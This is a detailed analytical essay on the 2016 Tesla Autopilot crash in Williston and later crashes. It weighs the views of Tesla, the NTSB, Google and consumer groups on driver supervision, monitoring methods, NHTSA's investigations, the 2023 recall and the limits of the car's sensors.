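People who accepted much the same facts about the two crashes drew four different lessons from them. Tesla held that the driver was responsible and that its system had worked as designed. The NTSB thought the system's design had encouraged the driver to misuse it. Google wanted to remove the human from driving altogether, and two consumer groups wanted binding safety rules before any such car reached the public. Google and one of the groups, Consumer Watchdog, had already taken their positions in 2015 and found new material for them in the crashes.

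### The driver was responsible

Tesla made its case on 30 June 2016 in a statement called "A Tragic Loss", which WRAL TechWire reprinted in full. Autopilot was off by default. To enable it, an owner had to acknowledge that it was new technology in a "public beta phase", a trial release to ordinary users, and that the driver kept control of the car and responsibility for it. Each time the driver engaged it, the car displayed a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The car also checked for hands on the wheel, gave alerts if it found none, and slowed down if the driver ignored the alerts. On this view, a driver who accepts those terms knows that watching the road is their job and is responsible for failing to do it.

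Tesla also argued that Autopilot saved lives. It counted one death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one in 94 million miles for all US vehicles, and expected the risk to keep falling as the software learned from more miles. If that is right, switching Autopilot off would lead to more deaths. Korosec (2016), in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Is Sticking With Autopilot*, reports that Musk chose to educate customers about the system instead of disabling it.

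On this view, regulators have little to do. Tesla described NHTSA's inquiry as "simply a preliminary evaluation" of whether the system had worked according to expectations. A regulator who agreed would check that the product worked as its maker said and that the maker had warned drivers, and would leave the rest to the driver.

A week later Tesla complicated its case. In a post that Fortune (2016) published, the company called the crossing truck a "challenging and unexpected emergency braking scenario", whether or not Autopilot was on. Brown's inattention mattered less if any driver would have struggled to stop. But if an attentive driver could have stopped, it matters more that the car allowed inattention for so long. Tesla later relied only on the driver's duty to pay attention. After a Model X driver died in March 2018, it said that the crash could only have happened because he was not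 doing so, according to Fortune's *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (2018).

NHTSA's closing report of January 2017 gave Tesla its strongest official support. The agency identified no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the automatic emergency braking, and no incident in which either failed to work as designed. It added that a driver who sees a threat should never wait for the car to brake.

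But NHTSA did not reason as Tesla had. Under US law, a driver's misuse does not automatically clear the maker, so the agency had to take several steps to reach its result:

1. Misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee may amount to a safety-related defect if it creates an unreasonable risk. NHTSA cited a 1975 appeals court ruling against General Motors for this.
2. Distractions of more than seven seconds, like the one that apparently preceded the Williston crash, are "uncommon, but foreseeable".
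3. NHTSA therefore ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and the company had built in safeguards.
4. Those safeguards appeared to address any unreasonable risk from misuse.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which NHTSA said only "appears" to be true. NHTSA described its track tests of the brakes in some detail, but it described no test of whether the warnings kept drivers attentive.

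The agency also wrote that closing the case "does not constitute a finding" that no defect exists, and it reserved the right to act later. It thought Tesla's information about the system's limits was perhaps not as specific as it could have been, and it did not investigate the name "Autopilot". It acknowledged that drivers do not always read the manual and said that makers therefore have "a responsibility to design with the inattentive driver in mind". Citing the closing report to show that the driver alone was responsible leaves out these qualifications. In an enforcement bulletin the previous September, NHTSA (2016) had told makers that they have a continuing obligation to look for safety problems and reduce the risks, including in automated technology.

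### The design invited misuse

In September 2017 the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Williston crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It attributed the overreliance partly to the automation's "operational design, which permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

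A Level 2 system is safe only if the driver keeps watching, so the driver is in effect part of the system. The NTSB cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom needs them to act. A designer who knows this cannot rely on the manual to keep drivers watching. Tesla's manual gave instructions about where to use Autopilot, and the car could identify the type of road it was on, but drivers could still turn the system on wherever the lane markings were adequate. Brown used it for 37 minutes on his last trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

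Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the Tesla lacked safeguards that should have kept Brown from using the system on certain roads. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, reposted the NTSB press release containing his remarks as *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* (2017).

The NTSB asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to make their Level 2 systems refuse to run outside the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the systems refuse to run outside those conditions, and to require makers to report crashes and the miles driven with the systems on. Because the NTSB sent its requests to all six makers, it evidently saw a weakness in the whole type of product, though it did not ask anyone to withdraw it.

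The truck driver's part in the crash needed a different remedy. The NTSB repeated its 2013 recommendations that NHTSA set standards for equipment that vehicles use to send each other their position and speed, and then require it on all new highway vehicles. Such equipment might have warned of the crossing truck even though the Tesla's own sensors did not.

Board member Christopher Hart agreed with the report and added a broader criticism, which Sumwalt joined. Hart wrote that early in the history of aviation automation, the industry often automated a task "because we can", and learned that this does not necessarily make the pilot and the machine work better together. Designers then began to focus on how well the two performed together. Hart thought Tesla had repeated the early mistake. He wrote that very few owners read the manual, that those who do may forget it, and that people impressed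 by what a car can do may experiment to see how much further it will go.

Hart also doubted a safeguard used in some systems, which stop the car in its lane if the driver ignores repeated warnings. On a fast road, a stopped car can cause a chain of collisions. He wrote that if there is no "graceful exit" when something goes wrong, it is worth asking whether to avoid the entire scenario. That goes further than the board's recommendations, because a better driver monitor would detect an unresponsive driver sooner but would not determine what the car should do next.

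The NTSB proposed confining these systems to the conditions they were designed for, but somebody has to define those conditions. The NTSB took Tesla's instructions to mean limited-access roads, which have ramps and no crossing traffic. The manual said "highways and limited-access roads", and Hart conceded that US 27A is arguably a highway. Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was designed for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings. The highway at the crash site had a grassy median about 60 feet wide. Even if the car had limited Autosteer strictly to roads that fit Tesla's own description, Brown might have been able to use it there. The restriction would have helped only if Tesla or a regulator had defined the conditions more narrowly.

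### The human should not be the backup

Google's argument began with its own trial in the autumn of 2012, when it lent its Lexus cars to employees from outside the project, who used the self-driving feature on the freeway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), they relaxed even though they had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop. Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, but decided to build a car that would never need a driver's attention.

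If this is right, improving a partly automated car can make its driver less attentive, because a driver whose car has made no mistakes for months has less reason to stay alert than one whose car makes a mistake every few miles. In March 2016, less than eight weeks before Brown died, Urmson told a Senate hearing that the automation eventually becomes so good that "people over-trust it, even when they're told they shouldn't", as reported in Consumer Watchdog's *Google Asks Senate Committee For Fast-Tracked Rules On Self-Driving Cars*, a reposted news story. By Google's reasoning, Tesla's reminders and acknowledgement screens could not have solved the problem, because Google's employees had agreed to similar terms.

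Google also thought that giving passengers controls could make a fully self-driving car more dangerous, because people might try to override the system when it was already making the best decision, according to NHTSA's summary of the company's letter. Google guarded against equipment failure with backup systems for steering, braking and computing.

The company wanted the law to allow such a car. Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*, asked Congress to let the Secretary of Transportation approve new technology that was at least as safe as existing standards require. He wanted a prompt, transparent federal process because 23 states had introduced 53 bills on self-driving cars in two years, with no common definitions. He also spoke on behalf of people who are blind or too old to drive, who gain nothing from a car that needs a licensed driver to supervise it.

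Google's trial is good evidence that people supervise badly, but it does not show that the software was ready to drive without them. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog made this point after the hearing by citing the 272 times Google's cars had handed control back to their test drivers. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at Duke University, told the senators that companies were rushing to field systems that were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment".

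Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that a trained safety driver can stay vigilant for hours but that ordinary people find this very difficult. His distinction supports Google's position, because it means the company could consistently use human backups during testing and refuse to rely on them once customers were in the car. The bus crash is weak evidence for either side, since a watchful test driver did not prevent it and it would also have happened with no one in the driver's seat.

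### The public became the test population

Consumer Watchdog objected to the way Tesla had released Autopilot. In a July 2016 letter to Musk, the group accepted that a trial release can make sense for an email service, but called it "unconscionable" for a system whose failure can kill. It quoted its president, Jamie Court, as saying that Tesla was using "our public highways as a test lab". His complaint has force because other people on the road had not agreed to the trial, whereas Tesla's owners had at least clicked through a warning. Tesla's own statement also lends the complaint some support, since the company was counting on its customers' miles to improve the software.

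In its letter, Consumer Watchdog also accused Tesla of contradicting itself by promoting Autopilot as if it could drive alone and then, after a crash, pointing out that it was a trial version and that drivers had to pay attention. If the marketing encouraged inattention, Tesla cannot simply blame the driver. Consumer Watchdog wanted Tesla to disable Autopilot until it was shown to be safe and, if the system returned, to accept liability for any crash that happened while it was engaged. The group noted that Volvo and Mercedes had already said they would accept liability when their self-driving technology was responsible for a crash.

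The groups mainly demanded binding rules. Later that month Consumer Watchdog wrote to NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, together with Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA. Rosekind had said that the agency could not stand idly by while it waited for perfect technology. Consumer Watchdog's *Robot Car Technology Requires Thorough Testing, Enforceable Safety Standards* quotes their reply, in which they called this a "false dichotomy". They objected to deploying technology they considered demonstrably dangerous without any minimum standard, and were not demanding perfection. They agreed that self-driving cars could save lives someday, but wanted thorough testing and enforceable standards, made through a public process, first.

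They also wanted NHTSA to use its existing powers, and criticised it for not seeking a recall of Autopilot. Five days before Brown's death, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) had filed a comment supporting the agency's broad authority to treat problems in new technology as defects.

A mandatory standard for automatic emergency braking would not have saved Brown if it had been based on the equipment then on sale. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers, and none had designed its brakes to respond to crossing vehicles in models up to 2016. The advocates therefore overreached when they wrote that such a standard might have prevented the Florida crash. They have a stronger case for rules on where a system may run and how it monitors the driver, because carmakers already had much of the technology for both.

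Consumer Watchdog wanted a human driver in Google's cars too. When California proposed requiring one in December 2015, Simpson said that the state had "put the public safety first" (Associated Press, *Eye on safety, California sets rules for self-driving cars*, 2015). This position is hard to reconcile with the group's complaint that Autopilot lulls drivers into trusting the car, since a person in Google's car could be lulled in the same way. The two positions are consistent only if a steering wheel is a last resort and not a reason to release unproven software.

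The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) complained that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, and California's DMV had failed to act on the groups' earlier request about Tesla's marketing. They added that three Americans had now died.

### A defect and a cause

NHTSA found no defect in Autopilot, and eight months later the NTSB listed Autopilot's design among the causes of a fatal crash. The two findings are compatible because a design can contribute to a crash without being a legal defect. NHTSA compared Tesla's cars with their competitors and looked for a pattern of failures across the fleet, while the NTSB was explaining a single crash.

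The agencies also looked at different software. NHTSA credited Tesla for its September 2016 update, which disabled Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver kept ignoring the warnings. The NTSB's finding about the cause of the crash was based on the earlier version in Brown's car.

The two reports are still hard to reconcile on Tesla's safeguards against misuse. NHTSA thought the safeguards appeared to have dealt with the risk, whereas the NTSB found that the way Autopilot monitored the driver's hands was "not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". Both can be true if the remaining risk was reasonable, for instance because Autopilot prevented enough other crashes. NHTSA calculated that crash rates fell after Tesla installed Autosteer, so this explanation depends largely on whether that calculation is sound.

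Neither report settles who was to blame. Someone can consistently believe that the truck driver broke the law, that Brown should have been watching the road, and that Tesla should have made it harder for him to stop watching.

Google and the NTSB also agreed that people are bad at supervising automation. The NTSB concluded that the car should monitor the driver more closely, while Google concluded that the car should not need a driver. Hart took a position between the two. He expected automation to save tens of thousands of lives by eventually replacing the driver, but he pointed out that airliners still carry pilots because nobody has found a safe way for automation to handle situations its designers did not foresee.

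The four positions come apart on five questions:

1. **Can a driver supervise a car that steers itself?** Tesla relied on warnings and reminders, the NTSB wanted stronger safeguards, and Google thought that ordinary drivers could not do it reliably.
2. **Is a known sensor limit a defect?** NHTSA treated the Tesla's inability to brake for crossing vehicles as normal for the industry. The consumer groups called it an obvious flaw that should have kept Autopilot off the road.
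3. **Did Autopilot reduce crashes?** Tesla said the data were "unequivocal". The NTSB said that nobody could determine the safety effects without reliable figures for the miles driven with such systems on.
4. **Who must be told about a crash, and when?** Tesla said it informed NHTSA immediately, but it made no public statement until 30 June, a delay that Consumer Watchdog called inexcusable.
5. **What should a regulator do before such cars go on sale?** Google wanted a federal power to approve new designs quickly, and the consumer groups wanted binding standards first. NHTSA relied mainly on guidance and on its power to order recalls afterwards.

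## Whether a driver can supervise a car that steers itself

Tesla depended on its customers to watch the road, so its cars needed a way to detect whether drivers were paying attention. The 2016 Autopilot had no camera facing the driver and monitored attention mainly through the steering wheel.

### How Autopilot checked for a driver

Autopilot checked whether drivers were engaged by measuring torque, the twisting force that their hands exert on the wheel. According to the NTSB, the weight of the hands was enough to register. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the Tesla investigation, explains that using the turn signal or the cruise control stalk also counted as a sign of engagement.

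If the car went too long without any of these signs, it warned the driver in stages:

1. A message on the instrument panel told the driver to hold the steering wheel.
2. After 15 seconds without a response, the car sounded a chime.
3. After another 10 seconds, it sounded a louder chime.
4. About five seconds later it began to slow down, staying in its lane. If the driver never responded, it would stop there with its hazard lights flashing.

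A driver could end the sequence at any stage by touching the wheel, and Autopilot then carried on as before. Joshua Brown's car did not limit how often a driver could do this.

The wait before the first message was much longer than the sequence itself. Brown's car ran version 7.1 of the software, which allowed one to five minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds above 45 mph. The message came later behind another vehicle than on a clear road, which is an odd choice because a vehicle ahead hides whatever is in front of it. At 45 mph or less, the car gave no warning unless it was taking a sharp enough curve.

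Tesla tightened the rules with version 8 in September 2016. On the roads that Tesla preferred for Autopilot, the first message came after two minutes with a clear road ahead, or three minutes behind another vehicle. Between 8 and 45 mph, it came after ten minutes. Version 8 also locked drivers out of Autosteer after three separate warnings, for an hour or until the next restart.

European rules were far stricter. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe had adopted a regulation, due to take effect in early 2018, that required lane-keeping systems to give a visual warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and perform a controlled shutdown after one minute.

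| Rule | First warning above 45 mph | Distance covered by then at 74 mph | Limit on hands-off driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7.1, in Brown's car | 1 to 5 minutes | 1.2 to 6.2 miles | None for a driver who touches the wheel when warned |
| Version 8, on preferred roads | 2 to 3 minutes | 2.5 to 3.7 miles | Lockout after three warnings |
| European regulation | 15 seconds | 0.3 miles | Shutdown after 1 minute |

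Brown last used a control 111 seconds before the crash, when he raised the cruising speed. If the timer restarted at that moment, version 8 would not have warned him either, because it waited at least 120 seconds at that speed. Under the European limits, the warning would have come 96 seconds before impact and the shutdown 51 seconds before impact.

### Twenty-five seconds in 37 minutes

Brown's last trip took 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. In those 37 minutes, the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1.1% of the time. The longest it went without detecting them was nearly six minutes. The car displayed the message seven times and followed it with the first chime six times, but it never sounded the second.

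The warnings lasted about two minutes in total, an average of 17 seconds each. Since the first chime came after 15 seconds, Brown apparently did not respond to the message, touched the wheel when he heard the chime, and let go again three or four seconds later. This is an inference from averages, but it suggests that he was awake and that the warnings worked as Tesla had designed them. Touching the wheel was enough to clear the warnings, but by letting go he disobeyed the manual, which told him to keep his hands on the wheel at all times.

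The lockout is a better argument for Tesla than the shorter timer. Brown received seven warnings in 37 minutes, so with the lockout he would probably have lost Autosteer well before the crash. But he could have got it back by restarting the car, and a driver who knows about the lockout can avoid it by touching the wheel more promptly, neither of which requires looking up at the road.

### Hands and eyes

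The NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate means" of judging a driver's engagement, mainly because driving is a visual task and torque doesn't measure where the driver is looking. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. Relying on torque can also trigger needless warnings for a driver who is watching the road with both hands in their lap.

The NTSB listed models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that used the same method as Tesla. Cadillac was about to sell a car that instead tracked the position of the driver's head with an infrared camera on the steering column.

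NHTSA had judged Tesla's safeguards more favourably, partly because of the lockout. Its investigators had also examined other Tesla crashes, and in most of them the driver and the car had less than three seconds to detect the danger and react. A lapse like Brown's, of at least seven seconds, looked exceptional.

NHTSA described long distractions like Brown's as uncommon, based partly on a 2012 General Motors study. The study recorded how long drivers looked away from the road in cars with adaptive cruise control, with and without automatic lane centring. Most glances lasted three seconds or less in both modes.

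Even if drivers rarely look away for long, their lapses can add up across many cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver looks away ten times a minute and that one glance in 2,000 lasts more than seven seconds. That driver will have one long lapse about every three hours and 20 minutes of driving. If each of the 43,781 cars in NHTSA's investigation used Autopilot for an hour a day, there would be about 13,000 such lapses daily across the fleet. Nearly all would be harmless because nothing would be crossing the road. But a safeguard against misuse has to deal with these rare long glances, so data on typical glances are little help in judging whether it works.

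### Watching a machine that seldom fails

General Motors also compared lane centring that worked perfectly with lane centring that did not. According to NHTSA's summary, drivers with the perfect version may have taken long glances away from the road slightly more often, which would be consistent with Google's argument.

A 1993 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, cited by the NTSB, found a similar effect. Volunteers at a flight simulation did two jobs by hand while automation handled a third, and they had to catch the faults that the automation missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation was consistently reliable or unreliable caught substantially fewer faults than people whose automation varied in reliability. When volunteers had only the automation to watch, however, they caught faults very efficiently. This result gives Tesla some support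 because it suggests that a driver with nothing else to do might supervise well for a while, but few drivers are so free of distraction on a long, straight road with a phone in reach.

Google tested self-steering cars on real freeways with its own employees, who had promised to stay attentive and were filmed. One of them still searched the back seat for a laptop, so a promise and a camera are not enough to keep everyone attentive. Ordinary customers, whom nobody is filming, have less reason to behave well. But in its account, Google gives no figures for how often the employees looked away and no comparison with the same people driving an ordinary car. People also reached into the back seat before cars could steer themselves, so the trial doesn't show how much of the inattention the automation caused.

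The dispute between Tesla and Google comes down to two quantities. Let *h* be the number of dangerous situations per mile that the automation cannot handle, and *m* the chance that the driver fails to deal with one of them in time. Then:

crashes per mile from failed supervision = *h* × *m*

Tesla expected that drivers would have to step in less often as its software learned. Google feared that, as a result, drivers would fail to step in a larger share of the times they were needed. If better software cuts the need to step in to a tenth and the share of failures triples, the roads are still safer. If that share rises more than tenfold, the roads become more dangerous. In 2016 neither company had published a measurement of that share.

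### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

Tesla's next well-documented fatal crash in the United States was a harder test of the torque measure. On 23 March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane on US Highway 101 and into the wedge of pavement between the freeway and an exit lane. It hit a damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph, and the driver died.

The NTSB reported in 2020 that Autopilot had been on for nearly 19 minutes before the crash. The car had given the driver two visual warnings and one audible warning, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the last minute, it detected his hands on the wheel for 34 seconds in total, but not in the final six. By that measure he was far more engaged than Brown. But the NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and was relying too much on Autopilot. It again listed Tesla's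 ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

A driver's hands can leave the wheel for six seconds for innocent reasons, so this crash alone cannot prove that steering-wheel torque is useless for monitoring drivers. NHTSA found much stronger evidence when it examined a group of similar crashes.

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, for reasons set out in its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). By then investigators had studied 16 collisions with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact.

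All eleven cars with detailed data had registered the driver's hands on the wheel in the lead-up to the impact, and none of their drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine of the cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine gave none at all during the final period of Autopilot use. Most of the drivers appeared to have met the monitoring system's requirements, yet they still drove into vehicles that had been in view for several seconds.

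NHTSA also found that drivers had their hands on the wheel in the final second before 37 of 43 crashes of various kinds. That figure is weaker evidence, because a driver who looks up at the last moment will grab the wheel.

In August 2022, the agency asked Tesla for "the evidence that justifies" the time a driver could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning (Insurance Journal, 2022).

### NHTSA changes its mind

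NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. It set aside 489 of them, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or the data were too thin. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
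- In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road.

The first group is the most relevant to supervision. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the danger was visible in the 109 cases where investigators could measure it.

| Time an attentive driver could have seen the danger | Crashes | Share |
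|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, then, the driver had at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 cases where NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. One of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, closely resembled Brown's. A Tesla at highway speed on a rural road hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it.

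The agency's closing summary went slightly beyond its measurements. It said all 211 drivers had adequate time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but investigators had timed only 109 cases, and in eight of those the driver had less than two seconds. The pattern is clear even without the uncertain cases.

In 2017 NHTSA also looked at mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about what the car is doing, and found only isolated events. On a Tesla, turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. By 2024 NHTSA had identified 111 crashes that followed this kind of cancellation. In 43 of the 55 it studied most closely, the crash came less than five seconds after Autosteer was cancelled. These drivers may have been watching the road but relying on Autosteer when it was already off.

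NHTSA blamed Tesla's design in particular. It compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier that combined weak monitoring with a system that placed few limits on drivers. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. The agency now also objected to the name "Autopilot".

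If Tesla was an outlier, better design could fix much of the problem, which supports the NTSB's approach over Google's. But nearly all of NHTSA's 956 cases are failures. They show how supervision breaks down but include almost no occasions when an attentive driver took over and nothing happened, so they cannot be used to estimate *m*.

### The recall

Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 Autopilot cars that it had built for the US market up to 7 December 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It also said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation, and it repeated that the driver is the operator of the car.

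The repair was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- It did the same near traffic signals and signs away from highways.
- On two models, warnings appeared in larger type and higher on the screen.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
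- Drivers could choose to engage Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, turning the wheel against Autosteer cancelled the cruise control too, so the car slowed noticeably.

The last item directly addressed mode confusion, but it was switched off when existing cars received it. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change the setting while the car was moving.

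On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24-009, into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the results of early tests. Twenty updated cars had already crashed, in all three of the patterns that investigators had identified, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many miles updated cars had driven. The test result is more worrying because, with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers could find no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings began. In cars without a working camera view of the driver, the update may have changed the consequences for repeated inattention without helping the car detect it any sooner.

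Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it only measures how many cars received the software, not how their drivers behave. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record that NHTSA has closed RQ24-009.

Some drivers evidently still stop supervising altogether. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the Transportation Secretary about 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from that year. Forty-three videos from a fleet of millions cannot show how common sleeping is, and some may be staged. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), his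 letter covered both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, which also obeys traffic signals but still requires an attentive driver. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or against drivers who use hats and sunglasses to defeat the camera.

### Cameras can misread attention too

The NTSB has now investigated two fatal crashes of cars with a camera that follows the driver's face. Such a camera should solve the problem that the board identified in 2017, since it checks whether the driver is watching the road. The board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concerns Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that uses this kind of camera and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

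On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a freeway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Neither Ford driver braked or steered, and three people died in the two crashes.

The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's entertainment and information screen. The driver looked up briefly from time to time, and each look at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system warns after five continuous seconds of looking away. A driver who repeatedly looks down for four and a half seconds and up for half a second spends 90% of the time looking away and never hears a warning. The NTSB concluded that such systems need to add up glances over a longer period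 to catch this pattern.

The Philadelphia driver was probably using her phone. Ford's system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in the same line of sight, so she could have used a phone in front of her without setting off a warning. The camera is harder to judge from this crash because she was also speeding and impaired by substance use, and the NTSB thought these factors may have interacted.

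In both crashes, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved at the last moment to avoid the stationary vehicles. Both cars missed them, but one then hit the barriers. Even an attentive driver in the Ford might have had little time to react, so the two deaths in Philadelphia and the one in San Antonio cannot all be blamed on poor monitoring.

An inattentive driver could easily reset Ford's camera system with a glance, just as a touch of the steering wheel reset Tesla's. A camera can be programmed to look for a longer pattern, and European and American insurance-backed testers already use stricter protocols. Torque sensing can't be improved in the same way, because torque on the wheel doesn't show where the driver is looking.

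### Evidence that would settle the question

It is almost settled that steering torque should not be relied on to monitor drivers. The crashes involving emergency vehicles showed that reminders and a hands-on check were not enough, contrary to Tesla's original claim.

It is still unclear whether any monitor can keep ordinary drivers attentive over months, and more crash reports will not answer that question. Researchers would need to record both the driver's eyes and the road ahead on a representative sample of trips, including uneventful ones. They could then count how often the driver had to step in and how often the driver did so late. The same people would also have to drive without automation, to separate the system's effect from their ordinary habits. In 2017 the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute was already running a similar study, with cameras facing the driver and the road in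 Level 2 cars from five manufacturers.

The study would have to last long enough for drivers to come to trust the system. If they intervened as reliably in the twelfth month as in the first, even as the software improved, Google's objection would be much weaker. If they got worse under torque monitoring but not under a camera that adds up their glances, the NTSB would have been right to ask for better monitoring. If they got worse under both, there would be a strong case for no longer relying on a human as backup.

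Manufacturers could also run a cheaper experiment, using remote updates to give randomly chosen groups of drivers different warning intervals, such as 15 seconds and two minutes, and comparing how quickly they respond when the car needs them. Tesla released its recall update gradually, which created a rough version of this comparison because cars with and without the update were on the road in the same weeks. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly figures, including miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update and the number of hands-on-wheel warnings. Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire first response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024).

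## Whether a known sensor limit is a defect

Joshua Brown died because neither he nor his car braked for the truck. He was inattentive, and Tesla had not designed the car to stop for crossing traffic. Critics who call this a defect may mean that the emergency brake should have responded to the truck, or that Tesla should have prevented a car with this limit from steering itself on roads where trucks cross. The evidence goes against the first claim but supports the second.

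### Why the car did not brake

The Tesla's emergency brake needed its camera and radar to agree, to avoid false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sensor catches 95% of real threats and raises a false alarm in one out of 1,000 harmless scenes. If their errors are unrelated, the two together catch about 90% of threats and raise a false alarm in one out of a million harmless scenes. But the car will not brake for anything that either sensor fails to recognise, and a crossing trailer was hard for both to recognise.

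The camera's software relied on images of the backs of vehicles, so it was not equipped to recognize the side of a trailer. NHTSA said that complex or unusual shapes could also delay or prevent recognition.

The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. If a Tesla is doing 74 mph and the car ahead is doing 60 mph, the radar measures a gap closing at 14 mph, which identifies the other car as moving traffic. A truck driving straight across the road has almost no speed in the Tesla's direction of travel, so the gap closes at about 74 mph, as it would for a road sign or a bridge. A radar that filters out fixed objects to avoid needless braking will therefore tend to filter out crossing trucks too.

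The camera's reliance on rear views only partly explains why the Tesla did not brake. With the cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera had detected but could not classify, as long as the radar detected it too. The NTSB found no record that the car had identified the truck at all, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object, so this fallback also failed.

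### The cost of false braking

Tesla could have made the system more sensitive, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Crossing traffic makes this trade-off especially difficult, because nearly every vehicle that approaches from the side either stops or clears the road in time. Suppose one crossing vehicle in a million would cause a crash. A system that detects 90% of these vehicles, and wrongly brakes for one in 10,000 of the harmless ones, would brake needlessly about 110 times for every crash it prevents.

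An automatic brake also had little time to act in the Williston crash. Based on NHTSA's estimate of the truck's acceleration, the front of the truck reached the Tesla's path only 2.0 to 2.5 seconds before the collision. To stop in time from 74 mph, the car would have had to start braking firmly 2.4 seconds before the collision.

If the emergency brake had engaged only once the truck was in the way, the car would have had almost no margin for a full stop, although braking late would still have reduced the force of the crash. To stop comfortably, the car would have had to predict that the truck would enter its lane.

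Google's car detected the bus but wrongly predicted what it would do. A Tesla that could detect crossing trucks would also have had to predict their movements, and an error would have done far more harm at 74 mph than at 2 mph.

### NHTSA's tests and survey

Carmakers had known about the limit for years. In 2007 NHTSA began sponsoring automatic-braking research by the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a group that Ford and General Motors had founded. The project's final report, in September 2011, confirmed that radar and cameras, alone or together, could prevent rear-end collisions or make them less severe.

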